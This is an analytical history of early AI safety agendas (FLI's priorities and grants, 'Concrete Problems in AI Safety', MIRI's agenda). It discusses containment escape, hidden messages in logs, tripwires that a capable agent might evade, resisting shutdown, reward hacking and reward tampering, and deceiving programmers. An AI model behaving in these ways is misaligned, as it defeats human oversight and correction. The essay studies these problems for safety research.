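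The FLI priorities name two obstacles to proving that an AI system will behave correctly. The first is that a robot acts in surroundings its designers only partly understand, whereas ordinary software runs on a machine whose behaviour its programmers know. Engineers might settle for proving that the robot acts correctly given what it knows. The second obstacle is learning, which makes the proof harder still. The usual guarantees in learning theory are "probably approximately correct" bounds, which state that with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's error will be no more than ε. Most of these bounds apply only to unrealistically simple settings, and even there a system may need a prohibitive number of examples before ε and δ are small enough to be useful.

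Under the same four headings, a reader can move in small steps from familiar engineering to much stranger problems. Security specialists already keep intruders out of computers. In the long-term half of the paper, Russell and colleagues ask them to consider attacks from "within", by an AI system trying to get out of its container. If nobody can build a container that holds every such system, engineers might have to design each system and its container together. The discussion of control begins with the choice between a human "in the loop" and one "on the loop", terms familiar from work on automation. It ends with corrigible systems, which do not resist correction or shutdown, and with the tendency of a capable agent to acquire resources. Russell and colleagues suggest experiments on simple systems that show this tendency. A researcher could run these experiments without taking a position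 on superintelligence.

The common headings also have a practical advantage, because some short-term work would keep its value whatever happened later. Tools that eliminate bugs in today's software, for example, would remove the same kinds of bugs from a far more capable system. The connection is weaker for control. A safe handover between a car and its driver depends on the driver being alert and having enough time. The long-term problem arises because a system might have a reason to prevent the handover, which a car does not.

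### How a verified system can still go wrong

Validity deals with what a proof leaves out. According to Russell and colleagues, a verification theorem about an agent has the form:

*If the environment satisfies φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies ψ.*

Here φ stands for the designers' assumptions about the world, and ψ for their written requirements. Even if the theorem is correct, the agent may still do harm in either of two ways.

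1. The assumption φ is false, and the agent's behaviour violates ψ.
2. The agent's behaviour satisfies ψ, but people find it highly undesirable.

The first kind of failure occurs when the assumption φ is false. Suppose engineers have proved that a robot vacuum cleaner will leave the floor clean as long as its dirt sensor works, which is φ in this case. If fluff covers the sensor, the proof is still correct but no longer applies, and the robot may leave the floor dirty.

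For the second kind, Russell and colleagues borrow an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The designers tell a robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, but it can also empty its container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The robot satisfies ψ, but the designers should have asked for a clean floor.

Some requirements are also harmless only while φ is true. Suppose ψ tells the robot to leave nothing loose on the floor, and φ includes the assumption that everything loose there is dirt. When someone drops an earring, the robot satisfies ψ by sucking it up. If φ had been true, ψ would have caused no trouble.

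A designer who wants to conclude that the robot will be beneficial therefore needs to know that φ implies ψ, that φ is true, and that behaviour satisfying ψ is actually good for people in that environment. The theorem establishes only the first. Engineers can test the second by observing the world, though they may overlook something. Nobody can formally prove the third, because "beneficial" has no formal definition. Russell and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to verify the specification itself, and add that people who verify software often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code.

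This is probably the most persuasive argument in the FLI priorities for a sceptical computer scientist. It requires no belief about superintelligence, and anyone who has worked with formal specifications will recognise the difficulty. The long-term half adds only the premise that a mistake in ψ does more harm when the system is more powerful and autonomous.

Writing a better ψ by hand may not be practical for such a system. Russell and colleagues imagine converting a whole body of law into a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Even a literal translation is far beyond present abilities, and it would work badly because legislators rely on people with ordinary human values to apply the law flexibly. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what someone does and infers what that person wants. Russell had helped develop this method,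 so the long-term agenda needed some of his own earlier research.

### Why so many researchers could accept the list

Russell and colleagues call their topics "examples", warn twice that the list is not exhaustive, and do not rank the topics. Researchers therefore have no reason to feel rejected if their speciality is missing, and they cannot tell from the list whether it was considered less urgent than another if it is included.

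The FLI priorities also rely on institutions that their readers already trusted. They are presented as a continuation of the AAAI panel of 2008–09, whose co-chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, both commented on the draft. They quote one subgroup's overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, along with some panellists' recommendation that researchers define the idea better. Their most alarming idea, that people might lose control of superintelligent systems, appears mostly as a series of questions in a passage from Stanford University's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project on the effects of AI.

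Rejecting the label "anti-AI" serves the same readers, since people who had spent their careers on AI were unlikely to join an effort they saw as an accusation. Russell and colleagues begin with AI's benefits, including the possible eradication of disease and poverty, and present safety research as a way to obtain them. They also invite readers to "extend or critique" MIRI's approach, so a researcher who thought MIRI was mistaken could contribute by explaining why.

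Russell and colleagues assume more background than any single reader would have. A lawyer would struggle with the passage on learning theory, and few programmers will know the legal literature on autonomous weapons, but neither has to read the other's part. For such a varied audience, Russell and colleagues mostly describe an area and say that research there "could be useful", whereas Soares and Fallenstein gave their readers fourteen specific technical problems. The looser approach works well for professors who can design their own projects, but it gives less help to a newcomer looking for a first problem.

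### The grant applicants

FLI soon had to write for grant applicants as well as potential signatories of a letter. Its longer document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, repeats much of the priorities document word for word but expresses the hope that "potential grantees" will not be discouraged from proposing topics it omits. FLI credits MIRI's technical agenda and Muehlhauser's list of strategic research projects as sources.

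The added questions are often specific enough for a proposal. Applicants could investigate whether an AI system might hide information in its log files with unusual text characters, or repeat an experiment in which a person plays a confined AI and tries to talk a human guard into releasing it. They could design "tripwires" that shut a system down if it uses memory or communication channels in unexpected ways. FLI wanted containment software to offer familiar tools and run efficiently, because AI researchers would not adopt it otherwise. The survey's sections on forecasting and policy give historians, economists and political scientists long-term questions to study, such as how governments have treated dangerous technologies and whether a project as large as the Manhattan Project could still be kept secret.

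The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015). Initial applications of 300 to 1,000 words were due on 1 March. FLI invited the best applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May and announced its choices on 1 July. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, publicised the call.

The Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals* set rules that would have been familiar to academics. Grants could pay for postdoctoral researchers or release a professor from teaching, and outside experts would review the full proposals in confidence. FLI did not require academic credentials, but it warned against "fishing for money", meaning presenting an existing research programme as safety work, and said it would reject such proposals. Russell and colleagues had encouraged researchers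 to see how much of their present work mattered for safety, but applicants for FLI's grants had to show that they would do work they were not already doing.

The call was narrower than the published priorities in another respect. *Request for proposals* (2015), the copy that AI researcher Bill Hibbard forwarded to a mailing list, excludes research whose main aim is to make AI more capable. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's fear that a large open field would help careless builders, although work on reliability can also make a system more useful. The call also gives priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if its abilities came to far exceed those of present systems, including near-term projects likely to be important first steps. FLI therefore did have a view about what mattered most, and stated it more plainly to applicants than Russell and colleagues had to the field.

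### Where the money went

About 300 applicants asked for $105 million, roughly fifteen times what FLI eventually awarded. Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million. Open Philanthropy explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that it added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. It described the call for proposals as the first that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

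FLI selected 37 projects. Its published funding totals range from $6.5 million to $7.1 million, while the individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.70 million. Sorting the projects by title gives a rough picture of the topics, though several could go in more than one group.

| Topic | Awards | Amount | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, secure and understandable systems | 15 | $2.17 million | Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon: explanations for complex AI systems |
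| Human values and ethics in machines | 9 | $1.66 million | Stuart Russell, Berkeley: value alignment |
| Economics, law, policy and forecasting | 8 | $0.92 million | Michael Webb, Stanford: the transition to an AI economy |
| Strategic research centre | 1 | $1.50 million | Nick Bostrom, Oxford |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | Moshe Vardi, Rice: AI and the future of work |

The two technical groups received about 57 percent of the money, in line with CSER's report in January that most of it would go to technical research. The winners included mainstream computer scientists who had never worked for a safety organisation, so FLI backed its appeal to academics with money. But it also funded specialists in superintelligence. The largest award by far went to Bostrom's centre for research on AI policy, and Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 for a project with the same title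 as MIRI's original agenda.

Some of the academics were not new to the subject either. Russell and five of the people thanked in the FLI priorities together won about $1.18 million. They were prominent in their fields and outside experts reviewed the proposals, so their success doesn't suggest anything improper. But their inclusion means the list of winners overstates how many researchers the published priorities had persuaded.

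### A list with room for everyone

Russell and colleagues' list includes labour economics, privacy, software bugs and self-improving machines, but they did not say which to work on first. They left readers to judge whether a dollar or a year spent on one topic would reduce the danger more than the same effort spent on another. MIRI, by contrast, had removed even topics it considered crucial if enough other people were working on them.

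The best reply comes from Open Philanthropy, which thought it premature to be confident about which research would matter once AI systems became advanced enough to pose serious risks. It therefore wanted people from many backgrounds to try different approaches. Besides, a specialist in verification can't easily become a labour economist, and can do useful work without knowing which subject matters more. FLI also planned to narrow its support later, spending the programme's remaining $4 million on the areas that proved most promising. It even funded work on the missing priorities, giving Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, $119,670 to model the choice between near-term and long-term safety work and recommend what the community should fund.

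This is a good defence of supporting many kinds of research in a first round, but a weaker defence of publishing no ranking. Open Philanthropy was just as uncertain, yet it named some directions it found especially promising "with low confidence", including systems that recognise when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Russell and colleagues could have done the same, though they probably had more to lose, because they would have been telling some of the people whose support they wanted that their work came second.

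Breadth also confused some applicants, who told Open Philanthropy that they could not tell which kinds of research were eligible. Open Philanthropy was more concerned that deep learning and other cutting-edge topics were somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected that money was part of the reason. FLI had advised finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Of the 32 research projects outside Bostrom's centre, only one mentions deep networks in its title. It was proposed by Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech, who planned to study how to predict when such a network will be wrong.

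## Concrete Problems and the case for working machine-learning researchers

Deep learning produced much of AI's progress in the years before 2016, but only a small share of FLI's first grants went to work on it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., June 2016) was written for researchers who used deep learning every day. It described five safety problems and proposed experiments on each. Researchers could begin many of these experiments with familiar software and without any opinion about superintelligence.

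### Why builders might do the work

People who train learning systems are often the first to see them fail, and they have the models and data to find out why. Few of them studied safety in 2016. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman reported that many machine-learning researchers "have wondered just how much safety research can be done today". If this doubt was holding researchers back, a list of experiments might have helped, while more warnings about AI would have made little difference.

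Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, described a similar reluctance at four White House symposia on AI that summer. Researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but when they talked about their own research, many of the topics were control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced systems. These researchers may have objected more to talk of superintelligence than to safety work.

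Conn was introducing an interview in which Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked Amodei about the paper. Amodei said his disagreement with people who worried about long-term risks was mostly tactical. He wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a system has a problem, tests it, finds that it has only part of the problem, and tries again. This would be a reason to write for experimenters even if theorists were easy to recruit, since someone who can't test an idea may pursue a wrong one for years.

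A year later Amodei added that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, even for someone with no interest in the long term. The blogger Jeff Kaufman recorded this view in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017). Kaufman asked why anyone would need to encourage the work if companies already want systems that do what people intend. Amodei answered that the work is more valuable in the long run than in the short run, so companies tend to do too little of it. He also thought machine learning had many more promising directions than researchers, so what people explored depended heavily on what interested them. If he was right, a paper that made safety problems interesting could easily shift some of the field's effort toward them.

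Amodei told Baum that he would not mind even if a large fraction of the field left safety to others, as long as enough people worked on it. He hoped that interesting results would attract more researchers, as they do elsewhere in science. Baum doubted that researchers always move towards the topics that most need attention, and thought too many might crowd into a popular one.

The weakness of this approach is that it favours dangers that researchers can reproduce now. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Chris Olah called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Experimenters would therefore often have to build small artificial worlds in which the problems occur. Amodei hoped solutions found there would also help with far more capable systems, but in 2016 he had no way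 to test that.

### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system produced harmful results the designer did not expect. This definition excludes a criminal's use of AI to attack someone and any harm that a company foresees and accepts.

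*Concrete Problems* sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The categories depend largely on the objective function, the formula that scores how well a system is doing. For a speech recogniser it might be the share of words the system gets right, and for a program that plays Go, the share of games it wins. Designers can choose the wrong objective, or know the right one but be unable to evaluate it often enough, for instance because it requires a person's careful judgement. Even with the right objective, a system may cause harm because it has learned from too little data or unsuitable data. The paper's recurring example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

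| Where the design went wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its camera, because it earns its reward when it sees no mess |
| Right objective, but too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because it can't ask about every stray object |
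| Right objective, but poor or insufficient learning | Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Right objective, but poor or insufficient learning | Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office |

These categories follow decisions that machine-learning researchers make whenever they build a system: what objective to set, how to supply feedback, and what data to train on. A researcher who works on one of these can find the matching safety problem without first learning a theory of intelligence. The categories overlap somewhat. A robot that learns from an easily checked substitute for its real objective, such as whether any dirt is visible, has more opportunity to score well without doing its job.

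Amodei and colleagues expected all five problems to grow for three reasons. Reinforcement learning was becoming more useful, and a system trained this way interacts with its surroundings much more closely than one that sorts photographs. Researchers were building more complex agents for more complex environments, where there are more things to damage and more ways to exploit a badly written objective. Systems were also becoming more autonomous. A person can often catch a mistake when a system only makes recommendations, but may not be able to correct it in time when the system runs an industrial process.

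### How the paper suits people who run experiments

Amodei told Conn's listeners that he began by looking for earlier work on how learning systems go wrong. He found a fair amount, but researchers in one area rarely drew on work in another, many results applied only to a particular use, and much of the work predated the then-recent advances in neural networks. He therefore wanted a paper that combined a review with an agenda.

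The literature review in "Concrete Problems" is longest for problems that machine-learning researchers had already studied. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. They refer readers to two existing surveys and outline the main methods, such as practising in simulation or letting a robot helicopter experiment freely only when it is high enough to recover. Side effects and reward hacking had less earlier work to review, so for those they mostly try to define the problem and suggest ways to begin. A machine-learning researcher could learn from the review that colleagues had worked on safety for years without necessarily calling it that, and find existing methods to compare with a new one.

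Each of the five problems also has a passage headed "Potential Experiments". For scalable oversight, the proposed experiments use what the authors call semi-supervised reinforcement learning. An agent normally receives its reward throughout training. Here it sees the reward in only a small fraction of cases, although the researcher still judges it on all of them. The experiments become harder in steps:

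1. Train an agent on a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and show it the reward in a random 10 percent of attempts. Compare its progress with that of an agent that always sees the reward.
2. Move to Atari video games and let the agent choose when to see its reward. It might ask how many points it scored when an enemy ship blew up, and then learn to recognise similar events by itself.
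3. Try a task with a more complicated reward, such as robot walking, and have a person supply the few rewards the agent sees.

A simple baseline for the first step is an agent that ignores every attempt without a visible reward. It learns slowly because it discards most of its experience, so researchers have an obvious result to beat. Amodei and colleagues thought success at this step was "quite likely", which would reassure someone unsure about entering a new field. They added that a good method would probably be useful for reinforcement learning whether or not it helped with safety.

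Engineers can already make some exploration safe with a simple rule, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Such rules work when the engineers know everything that could go wrong, which is much less likely for an agent that runs a power grid. For safe exploration, *Concrete Problems* proposes a set of simulated environments with traps that would catch careless agents but follow enough of a pattern for a clever agent to avoid. The traps would need to be varied because an agent could otherwise memorise them. Machine-learning researchers often compare their methods on shared tests of this kind, so the proposal would give them a familiar way to compete over safety.

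Soares and Fallenstein had also given their readers specific problems, but solving one required a definition or a proof. Someone who tries the pole-balancing experiment will learn fairly soon whether it worked, and may have something to publish either way.

### A speech recogniser that knows when it is uncertain

The most detailed proposal concerns distributional shift, in which a system meets data unlike the data it learned from. Some of the authors had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make many mistakes on noisy ones while remaining very confident. Concrete Problems proposes a recogniser whose confidence would stay accurate in such conditions, even if its transcriptions got worse.

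Such a recogniser is well calibrated, meaning that if we take all the words to which it assigns confidence *c*, the share it gets right is *c*:

*P(word is correct | stated confidence = c) = c*

The figures below are invented to show what the experiment requires. Each system transcribes 1,000 words of clean speech and 1,000 words of noisy speech.

| System | Speech | Words | Stated confidence | Words correct |
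|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Original | Noisy | 1,000 | 90% | 600 |
| Every confidence reduced by 30 points | Clean | 1,000 | 65% | 950 |
| Every confidence reduced by 30 points | Noisy | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Improved | Clean | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Improved | Noisy, clearer words | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Improved | Noisy, less clear words | 500 | 30% | 150 |

The original system is well calibrated on clean speech, but on noisy speech it reports 90 percent confidence and gets only 60 percent of the words right. Reducing every confidence by 30 points corrects this but makes the system underconfident on clean speech. This would fail the test, because "Concrete Problems" calls for the improvement without any loss of performance on the original kind of data.

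The improved system still gets only 600 of the noisy words right, but it separates the words it probably got right from those it probably got wrong. A person who checks the 500 doubtful words will find 350 of the 400 mistakes. Calibration alone would not guarantee this, because a system that assigned 60 percent confidence to every noisy word would also be calibrated on noisy speech but would not show which words to check.

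The difficulty is that the system must do this for conditions it did not train on. Amodei and colleagues write *p₀* for the distribution of the training data and *p\** for the distribution the system meets in use. One standard method assumes that the two differ only in which inputs *x* are common, while the relation between an input and its correct output *y* stays the same:

*p₀(y | x) = p\*(y | x)*

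Researchers can then weight each training example by *p\*(x) / p₀(x)*, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. Suppose noisy recordings make up 2 percent of the training data but 50 percent of the recordings the system receives in use. Each noisy training example gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.02 = 25, and each clean one gets about 0.5. A few unusual noisy recordings can therefore distort the result. The method cannot correct for noisy speech if the training data contain none.

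Researchers also can't test the assumption without correct transcriptions of the new speech, which they usually lack, so the method may fail without anyone noticing. Amodei and colleagues therefore discuss methods that estimate only how often a system is wrong. These may work even when the system can't produce a good transcription, because they only have to detect that its error rate is high. They also rely on assumptions, for instance that certain kinds of error occur independently of one another.

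Concrete Problems uses speech systems as an example of technology with relatively limited potential to cause harm. It probably includes this experiment because speech researchers had the data, were familiar with the failure, and would benefit from fixing it. The same ability would matter more in the paper's other example, an agent that wrongly but confidently concludes that a region needs more electricity and overloads the grid.

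### Was it written for industry laboratories?

People associated the paper with industry from the start. Christiano and Brockman said Google Brain researchers had led it. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed it on FLI's website and praised "industry research labs at Google and OpenAI" for leading collaboration on safety. In the trade press, eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) presented the paper as Google's second recent step on AI safety, two weeks after news that its DeepMind group was working with Oxford researchers on a way to interrupt AI systems.

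These accounts describe who produced the paper, but even for that purpose the industry label is incomplete. Two of the six authors, Steinhardt and Christiano, were at universities, and OpenAI was then a non-profit. Christiano also did a minority of his work as a contractor, partly at OpenAI. An FLI grant supported him, so FLI's programme for funding academic research helped pay for a paper that the press credited to Google.

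Amodei and colleagues hope that "the AI and machine learning communities" will anticipate and understand the problems. They ask for nothing that only a company could provide, such as pre-release product tests or accident reports. A graduate student could run one of the proposed experiments, balancing a simulated pole, on an ordinary computer. Industry laboratories would have had an advantage in experiments with advanced speech systems and real robots, but university groups worked on both. The paper's intended readers were therefore people who trained learning systems, whether in companies or universities.

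The authors' announcements support this reading. Olah said that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that he and his co-authors wanted to base it on real machine-learning research. He called for "rigorous, open, cross-institution work". Christiano and Brockman hoped to inspire more people to work on safety "whether at OpenAI or elsewhere", and invited readers to propose future papers. Olah also described thinking about risks as part of being "a responsible steward" of a new technology, a message meant more for the public and the press than for researchers choosing an experiment.

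Amodei told Conn's listeners that he had seen a gap between the scattered technical literature and the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky on machines smarter than people. He found their writing thought-provoking, but wanted to study systems that researchers were already building or would probably build within a few years. His main goal was "to get some good technical research done". He also mentioned that Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI and co-author of the 1994 warning about unsafe agents, had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, and that Concrete Problems had overcome this objection by describing problems someone could write a paper on. Etzioni's praise shows that a sceptic could approve of the list, though it did not commit him to working on it.

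The paper was also relevant to people looking for grants. On 22 June 2016 Karnofsky recommended it on behalf of Open Philanthropy, both as a guide to how tractable the risks were and as an example of the research his organisation would be "most excited to fund". An academic with no interest in working for Google could take this as a hint about where to find money. Karnofsky disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. His recommendation is good evidence of what the organisation wanted to support, but not an independent judgement of the paper. Krakovna's praise is not independent either, since the authors thank her for detailed feedback.

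Amodei and Olah, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, later described how they compiled the list in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's founders. Amodei joked that he had begun the paper to avoid some other project. He and Olah had wanted to connect safety, which people usually discussed abstractly, to the machine learning of the time. The next speaker, almost certainly Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project", because many people did not take safety seriously. The founders were discussing Olah's work at Google, and the speaker recalls talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. The aim was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions.

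Olah also thought that the paper had not aged well as a list and that its problems were "not really the right problems", though he still valued it as "a consensus-building exercise". His recollection came years later, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from 2016, and experience may have changed his view of which problems mattered. But he was describing his own actions when he recalled the 20 conversations, and his account suggests that other researchers at Google Brain had to be persuaded before they could be counted on as readers.

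### How real systems fail

The most direct criticism comes from Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They matched three of the five problems to real cases and found that the main causes were often the behavior of companies and other people rather than the technology.

Raji and Dobbe chose self-driving cars as their example for safe exploration, because companies improve them with data from public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software did not identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a system for reviewing operators' behavior but rarely used it. According to Raji and Dobbe, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". They also discuss a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016,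 when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, but investigators found that he relied on it too heavily and did not understand its limits. In both cases people had a way to intervene but did not use it properly.

Raji and Dobbe's main example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed customers' private viewing records, and a group of customers sued. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have conceded without a law protecting such records. They also point to harm that occurs before a system takes any action, such as the treatment of poorly paid workers who label disturbing images for training. A better objective function would not help these workers, because the harm comes from how companies obtain training data.

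To illustrate scalable oversight, they describe a cancer adviser that IBM built with its Watson system for the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The center spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law barred access to patient records, so Watson learned from medical guidelines and journal articles instead. After regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. But four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

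Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers should study engineering practice, test their categories against real failures, and consult the people a system affects as well as its designers. They think safety researchers usually focus on what developers can control and assume that designers mean well.

Amodei and colleagues limit "Concrete Problems" to accidents, though they say they strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy. If Netflix knowingly traded its customers' privacy for better recommendations, that was not an accident by their definition. They also warn that technical methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers.

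A better reply is that Raji and Dobbe did not examine distributional shift, the problem that fits several of their cases best. A car that misses a pedestrian outside a crosswalk or mistakes a truck for the sky may well have met a scene unlike those it learned from, and a medical advice system that can't adjust to a new drug has a similar problem. A car that detected its own uncertainty might have slowed down or warned its driver. Amodei and colleagues also warned that designers would train systems on easily evaluated substitutes for the real objective, and Watson's reliance on guidelines instead of patient records is close to that.

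But this does not answer the point about oversight. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a system could check risky actions with a person, and they worry that it would ask too often or act too fast for the person to judge. They do not discuss a supervisor who has enough time to judge but is looking at a phone. Machine-learning researchers could study how to hold a driver's attention, but they could not make Uber's managers review their operators. Raji and Dobbe also think that some tasks cannot safely be given to machine learning at all. They note that IBM had more success when it applied Watson to genetic data, which are structured and consistently recorded. The researcher who trains such a system often does not decide whether a hospital should use it.

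## The same dangers described to different readers

The MIRI and FLI agendas and Concrete Problems all describe machines that resist shutdown, exploit a badly written objective, or do damage while pursuing a harmless goal. The overlap is easy to miss because the documents use different terms and deal with machines of different abilities.

| Danger | MIRI agenda | FLI priorities | Concrete Problems |
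|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Corrigibility, the main subject of the part on error tolerance | A paragraph in the long-term discussion of control | A passing mention under side effects |
| Gaming the objective | Agents that seize control of what they observe | A vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt and collects it again; agents that control their own reward | Reward hacking, one of the five problems |
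| Doing damage on the way to a goal | "Domesticity", one of the technical problems | "Domestic" goals, a phrase in a list of research topics | Negative side effects, one of the five problems |

### Switching a machine off

Programmers can usually correct an AI system by shutting it down and changing its code. MIRI is concerned about a system smart enough to acquire new hardware or create other agents before they try to correct it. Such a system would have a reason to interfere, because it is less likely to achieve its present goal if someone gives it a different one. Soares and Fallenstein expect that a system penalised for trying to deceive its programmers would find ways around the penalties that don't meet the written definition of deception. They would prefer an agent that has no incentive to deceive anyone.

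They reduce this to a toy "shutdown problem". The designer has to write preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it. In an invented example, finishing its task is worth 10 points to the agent. If shutting down is worth nothing, the agent does better by stopping people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 15 points, it does better by pressing the button itself. It has no reason to interfere only if shutting down is worth exactly 10 points. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, had proposed a technique called utility indifference that aims for this balance. MIRI considers it only a partial solution. Even in the toy version, an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to repair it if it breaks.

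Russell and colleagues make the same argument without assuming a superintelligence. A system that chooses whatever best completes its task will avoid anything that stops it from continuing, including attempts by people to deactivate it or use it for something else. They cite the paper on corrigibility by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, and say that theoretical and practical work on the subject looks tractable.

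Concrete Problems covers shutdown in only a sentence and a parenthesis. While discussing side effects, Amodei and colleagues mention a method in which an agent and a person work together towards the person's goals. They note that this method could help ensure that the agent doesn't block the person from shutting it down, and they call shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right". An experimenter in 2016 could end any training run by stopping the program, so there were few real failures to study. But this can't fully explain the brief treatment, because the paper proposes small artificial worlds for studying other problems, and one of those could have included an off switch.

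### Gaming the objective

MIRI presents its version of this problem while discussing how to measure intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring agents by how well they obtain reward in unfamiliar environments, where the reward depends on what the agent observes. MIRI objects that the highest scorers would probably seize control of their own observations instead of changing the world as the designers intended. Punishing them for trying would only give them a reason to "deceive and mollify the programmers" until they were powerful enough to do as they liked. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a score that depends on what happens in the world, which leads them to the problem of how an agent could find diamonds in a world model that contains no atoms.

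The vacuum cleaner in FLI's example exploits its objective by dumping dirt and collecting it again, which takes no cleverness. In the long-term half of their paper, Russell and colleagues also describe a more dangerous version, in which sophisticated agents try to manipulate or directly control their reward signals. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. A reader who accepts the vacuum cleaner example has already accepted most of the reasoning about agents that control their own reward.

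Amodei and colleagues have a very similar robot, which earns rewards for cleaning up messes and therefore makes more of them. They add an analysis of why this keeps happening, and trace it to six sources:

- **Partial views.** An agent's reward has to depend on what it can observe, which is why the office robot gains by switching off its camera.
- **Complexity.** The more complicated a program is, the more likely it is to contain a bug that the agent can use to raise its reward. It is possible, for instance, to run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario.
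- **Abstract goals.** If a neural network judges whether the agent has succeeded, the agent may find strange inputs that fool the network.
- **Goodhart's law.** A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it does more cleaning. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it can pour bleach down the drain.
- **Feedback loops.** A program that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, so clicks no longer indicate which advertisements are useful.
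- **Physical rewards.** Some sensor or circuit has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom could tamper with it.

The last source is MIRI's observation-channel problem, described in engineering terms. Amodei and colleagues add that if a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. This is about as alarming as anything in the MIRI agenda, but it comes at the end of a list that includes bleach and advertising. They also suggest "trip wires", weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system to catch an agent that exploits them. They warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm, which is the same objection Soares and Fallenstein raised to penalties for deception. Readers of Concrete Problems therefore did meet the idea of a machine that hides its intentions, though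 only briefly.

The texts differ more in the work they propose for the reader. Soares and Fallenstein want a better definition of success. Amodei and colleagues want experiments with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning a high reward. Earlier researchers had shown that standard reinforcement-learning agents use the box instead of pursuing the real objective. An experimenter could attach one to almost any simulated environment and try to train an agent that isn't fooled by it. An even better simulation would have physics rich enough for the agent to distort its perceptions by altering the light around itself, without a special box.

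Both groups also cite the circuit that became a radio. Soares and Fallenstein treat it as a modest preview of what a superintelligent machine might do, and they expect the real surprises to be far greater. Amodei and colleagues present it as one of many cases in which a program found a formally correct but unexpected solution. They then discuss game-playing agents that win by exploiting glitches, which many of their readers would have seen firsthand.

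### A robot, a vase and a penalty

The change of reader probably shows most clearly in how the agendas discuss limiting an agent's impact. MIRI asks how to tell an agent to leave the physical world alone when its own memory is a physical object. Russell and colleagues mention "domestic" goals of limited scope among several topics that might help explain why agents acquire resources. *Concrete Problems* begins with a robot that knocks over a vase. All three draw on work from Oxford. MIRI cites a paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, Russell and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and *Concrete Problems* cites a 2012 piece by Armstrong on reduced impact. The vase example therefore comes partly from the literature on superintelligence, though readers didn't need to know that literature to understand it.

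Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room. The direct route goes through a vase, and going around it takes longer, which loses the robot 2 points. With no other instructions, the robot breaks the vase because that scores 10 points instead of 8. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need one for scratched walls, damaged sockets and everything else in the building.

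Amodei and colleagues discuss a more general penalty on any change to the environment. In the example, the robot's score becomes

*score = 10 − detour cost − λ × change*

for a delivered box, where λ is the weight of the penalty. Let the broken vase count as one unit of change. Moving the box is also a change, so let that count as one unit too. The robot can always stand still and score 0.

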